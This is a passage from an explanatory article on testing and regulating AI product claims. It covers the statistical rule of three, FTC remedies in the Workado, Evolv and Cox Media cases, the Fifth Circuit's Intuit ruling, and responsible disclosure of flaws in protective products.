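Suppose the company plays 300 genuine calls to the filter and it blocks none of them. The false positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* genuine calls without a false alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

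Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that a filter with a rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean this particular filter has a 95% chance of being good, because that also depends on how many bad filters are on the market.

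For a product that handles a million calls a month, 300 trials aren't many.

| Genuine calls tested, with none blocked | Rate probably below | Genuine calls blocked in a month could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99 |

The rule applies only if there were no false alarms. With one false alarm, the upper limit is about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials. The tester can't discard that result and start again, because a filter with a true false-alarm rate of 1% has about an even chance of completing 300 trials without a false alarm at least once in 14 attempts. A seller that reports one perfect test should say how many tests it ran in total.

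The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred calls from the same ten friends are closer to ten trials than to 300. The rule also applies to misses. If the filter stops all 300 staged scams, its miss rate for scams like those is probably below 1%, but the result is weak evidence of how well it would stop a scammer with a new method.

### What each remedy repairs

A buyer's pilot can protect the buyer from now on, but it can't help people who have already paid for a product sold on a false claim or been harmed by a false alarm. Official remedies cover some of these losses, but rarely all.

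Workado had advertised 98% accuracy for its AI-text detector. The FTC's *Decision and Order* prescribes the wording of an email the company had to send its subscribers. The email says that, according to the FTC, Workado "didn't have proof to back up those claims", and that Workado has stopped making them. The company then says it hopes customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". The email doesn't offer a refund or a better accuracy figure, or advise customers to reconsider decisions they based on the detector's flags. A freelance writer who lost work because of a flag won't get the email.

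Workado paid nothing. The law that prohibits deceptive practices doesn't allow the FTC to obtain monetary penalties for a first violation, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*.

Two groups asked the FTC for a stronger order. EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, wanted independent tests of Workado's detector, since ordinary customers can't check its accuracy. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted Workado to publish its detectors' performance and tell customers they could cancel. The FTC declined, replying that the order already requires Workado to have sufficient evidence for any claim about how well its products work.

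That is a reasonable answer to the demand for independent testing, which could be expensive for a small company. But the order restricts only what Workado claims, so the company can keep selling the detector without giving any accuracy figure, and customers would know no more about its errors than before. Requiring Workado to publish its test results would have fixed this.

Schools that had bought Evolv's weapons scanners got more practical help, because some could cancel their contracts. Evolv (2024) stressed that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products. But *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) says the FTC's first charge was that Evolv had made false and unsubstantiated claims about the scanners' effectiveness. Both can be true, because a scanner may find many weapons and still find fewer than its maker advertised. That is a good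 reason to let each school decide whether to keep its scanners. However, the right to cancel covered only contracts from a 15-month period, and it doesn't return money schools have already spent.

Of these remedies, only payments can make up for money already lost. Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Updates* (2026) describes the $930,000 from Cox Media Group and two other firms over their "Active Listening" service as penalties. "Settlement payments" would be more accurate, given the rule on first violations.

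| Remedy | Example | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsupported claims | Workado, Evolv | What future buyers read | Losses of existing customers |
| Notice to customers | Workado | Their belief in the old figure | Their money, and harm to people they wrongly accused |
| Record-keeping | Workado | The regulator's ability to check the next claim | The public's ignorance, since the records aren't published |
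| Right to cancel | Evolv | The rest of the contract | Past payments, and customers with other contract dates |
| Payment | Cox Media Group | Some of the money lost | Whatever the product did or failed to do |
| NAD recommendation | Nanit, SafelyYou | The advertisement, without a lawsuit | Everything else, and the seller can refuse |

The recommendations of NAD, the advertising industry's review body, are voluntary, but Nanit and Kami Vision both agreed to drop claims without a lawsuit. For a family about to buy a fall-detection camera, a quick correction may be more useful than a stronger order several years later.

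### The Fifth Circuit's ruling on the FTC's own hearings

The FTC has traditionally pursued false advertising in two ways. It can sue in federal court, as it did with Evolv, or bring the case before one of its own administrative law judges. The FTC's commissioners hear appeals from those judges and can order the company to stop. On 20 March 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that it is unconstitutional for the FTC to bring deceptive advertising claims before its own judges.

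In this case, which didn't involve AI, Intuit advertised its TurboTax Free Edition as free for "simple tax returns", which most Americans don't have. The FTC first sued in California, where a judge refused to stop the ads while the case continued. The FTC then dropped that lawsuit and brought the case in-house, where it won and ordered Intuit not to advertise any of its products as free for the next 20 years unless it met detailed conditions.

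The court cancelled that order in *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026). It relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for securities fraud through its own judges. The court reasoned that the American Constitution gives federal courts the power to decide disputes over "private rights", which include the kinds of claim that English and American courts have traditionally heard, such as fraud and deceit. It considered deceptive advertising close enough to fraud and deceit that a federal court must decide it too, because all three depend on a false statement that matters to the listener.

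The FTC answered that someone suing for fraud usually has to prove intent and damage, while the FTC has to prove neither. Jones accepted the difference but held that it was too small to matter, since securities fraud and ordinary fraud aren't identical either. The FTC also pointed out that Congress had let it hear such cases for 110 years. Jones replied that long practice can't turn a private right into a public one.

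The best historical argument for the FTC comes from the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, which argued that the lawmakers who created the agency deliberately limited it to orders about future conduct and left monetary remedies to the courts. *Jarkesy* was about financial penalties, but Intuit faced only an order to change its ads. Jones treated that order as similar to an injunction, which courts have also traditionally issued.

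The ruling covers only deceptive advertising, and the court left open whether the FTC can still hear cases about unfair practices. It doesn't change what counts as deceptive or decide whether Intuit's ads misled anyone. In the Workado case, EPIC had also asked the FTC to call the company's conduct unfair, and that request now matters more. The FTC declined in 2025. It might be tempted to agree in a similar case today, though a court could object if "unfair" were only a new label for a false advertisement.

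The Fifth Circuit's decision affects refunds most. In 2021, the Supreme Court decided that the FTC can't use its power to seek injunctions in federal court to recover customers' money. That left the in-house process as the FTC's only way to recover money unless a company had also broken a specific rule or another statute, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026). Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) concludes that the Fifth Circuit's decision effectively closes the main way to recover money in that circuit.

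Suppose the scam-call filter's seller is in Houston and took $3 million from customers with its promise of "99% protection". The FTC can still sue to stop the ad, but it would have trouble getting the money back. It would have a better chance if the seller had also broken a telemarketing rule, as the FTC alleged in its case against Air AI. A state could also sue under its own consumer law. The ruling may also matter outside the three states, because a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, and most online sellers have customers in Texas.

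The government decided not to appeal because the ruling largely follows *Jarkesy*, is narrow, and still lets the FTC go to court, the Department of Justice (2026) told the Speaker of the House in a letter of 9 June. The department added that the parties hadn't fully developed the argument about the difference between penalties and orders to stop. This leaves the FTC room to make that argument in another circuit.

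Five days earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled 8–1 that a different agency, the Federal Communications Commission, can issue fines without a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that those fines aren't binding, because a company can refuse to pay until the government proves its case from the beginning in a jury trial. The decision doesn't help the FTC defend its process, since an FTC order to stop becomes binding without such a trial and Intuit's case didn't rest on the right to a jury. But Congress could use the decision as a model for a new process. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has asked Congress for a simpler law that would let the FTC recover customers' money in court.

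Settlements will probably continue much as before. Jones stressed that Intuit had never consented to the FTC's process, whereas a company that settles does. The final orders against Cox Media Group and its two suppliers came five months after the ruling. But a seller with a good lawyer may now hold out for easier terms, because the FTC has less to threaten it with if talks fail.

### What an honest maker should publish

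The records that the FTC ordered Workado to keep are a useful list for makers that have never been in trouble. The company must keep its test methods and the reasons for them, the test data and its source, and the full analysis, including counts of each kind of right and wrong answer. It must also record how it kept training data out of the test and why the test suits the ways people are likely to use the product. Perhaps most valuably, it must keep evidence against its claims, including customer complaints.

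The order requires Workado only to keep these records. An honest maker should publish a summary that customers can understand. The scam-call filter's maker could write something like this:

> In a March test on a million calls to home phones, version 4 stopped 80% of scam calls and sent 1% of genuine calls to voicemail. More than half of the calls it diverted were genuine. It doesn't check text messages. Check your voicemail every day if you are expecting an important call.

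A longer page could give the threshold, the number of tests, results for different groups of callers, and what happened when testers tried to get past the filter. It should also give both callers and customers an easy way to report a blocked call, since the customer may not know that anybody called.

Makers can fairly object that too much detail helps scammers, since a list of the features that make a call look suspicious would show them what to avoid. But error rates and test conditions reveal very little, and a maker can show the rest to an outside tester who agrees to keep it confidential.

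### How to report that a protection has failed

Researchers who defeat a product face a similar problem. Suppose one finds a trick that gets every scam call past the filter, and scammers already use it in 10% of their calls. If the filter still stops 80% of the rest, it stops 7,200 of 10,000 scam calls a month instead of 8,000. A headline that calls the filter useless could persuade people to switch it off and expose themselves to those 7,200 calls. But a paper with exact instructions could lead every scammer to adopt the trick, and the filter would then stop no scam calls.

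The researcher should tell the maker about the flaw first and set a date for publishing it, perhaps 60 days later. If the maker can fix it with an update, customers lose little by waiting. The date matters because a maker has little reason to hurry if nobody else will find out.

Delaying disclosure is harder to justify for an attack such as LightShed, which targets cloaking tools, because no update can protect pictures that other people have already saved. During the delay, artists might also post more pictures that they would otherwise have kept offline. Researchers should warn users promptly in general terms, even before the maker has an answer, and hold back any software that would let an unskilled copier repeat the attack. They can share that software with the maker and with other researchers who want to check the result.

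A useful warning covers which versions the researchers tested, how much skill the attack takes, what the product still does, and what to do instead. For example, an artist might keep new high-resolution work behind a login page. Someone with the scam-call filter might leave it on but hang up on anyone who asks for money, then call the bank on the number printed on the card.
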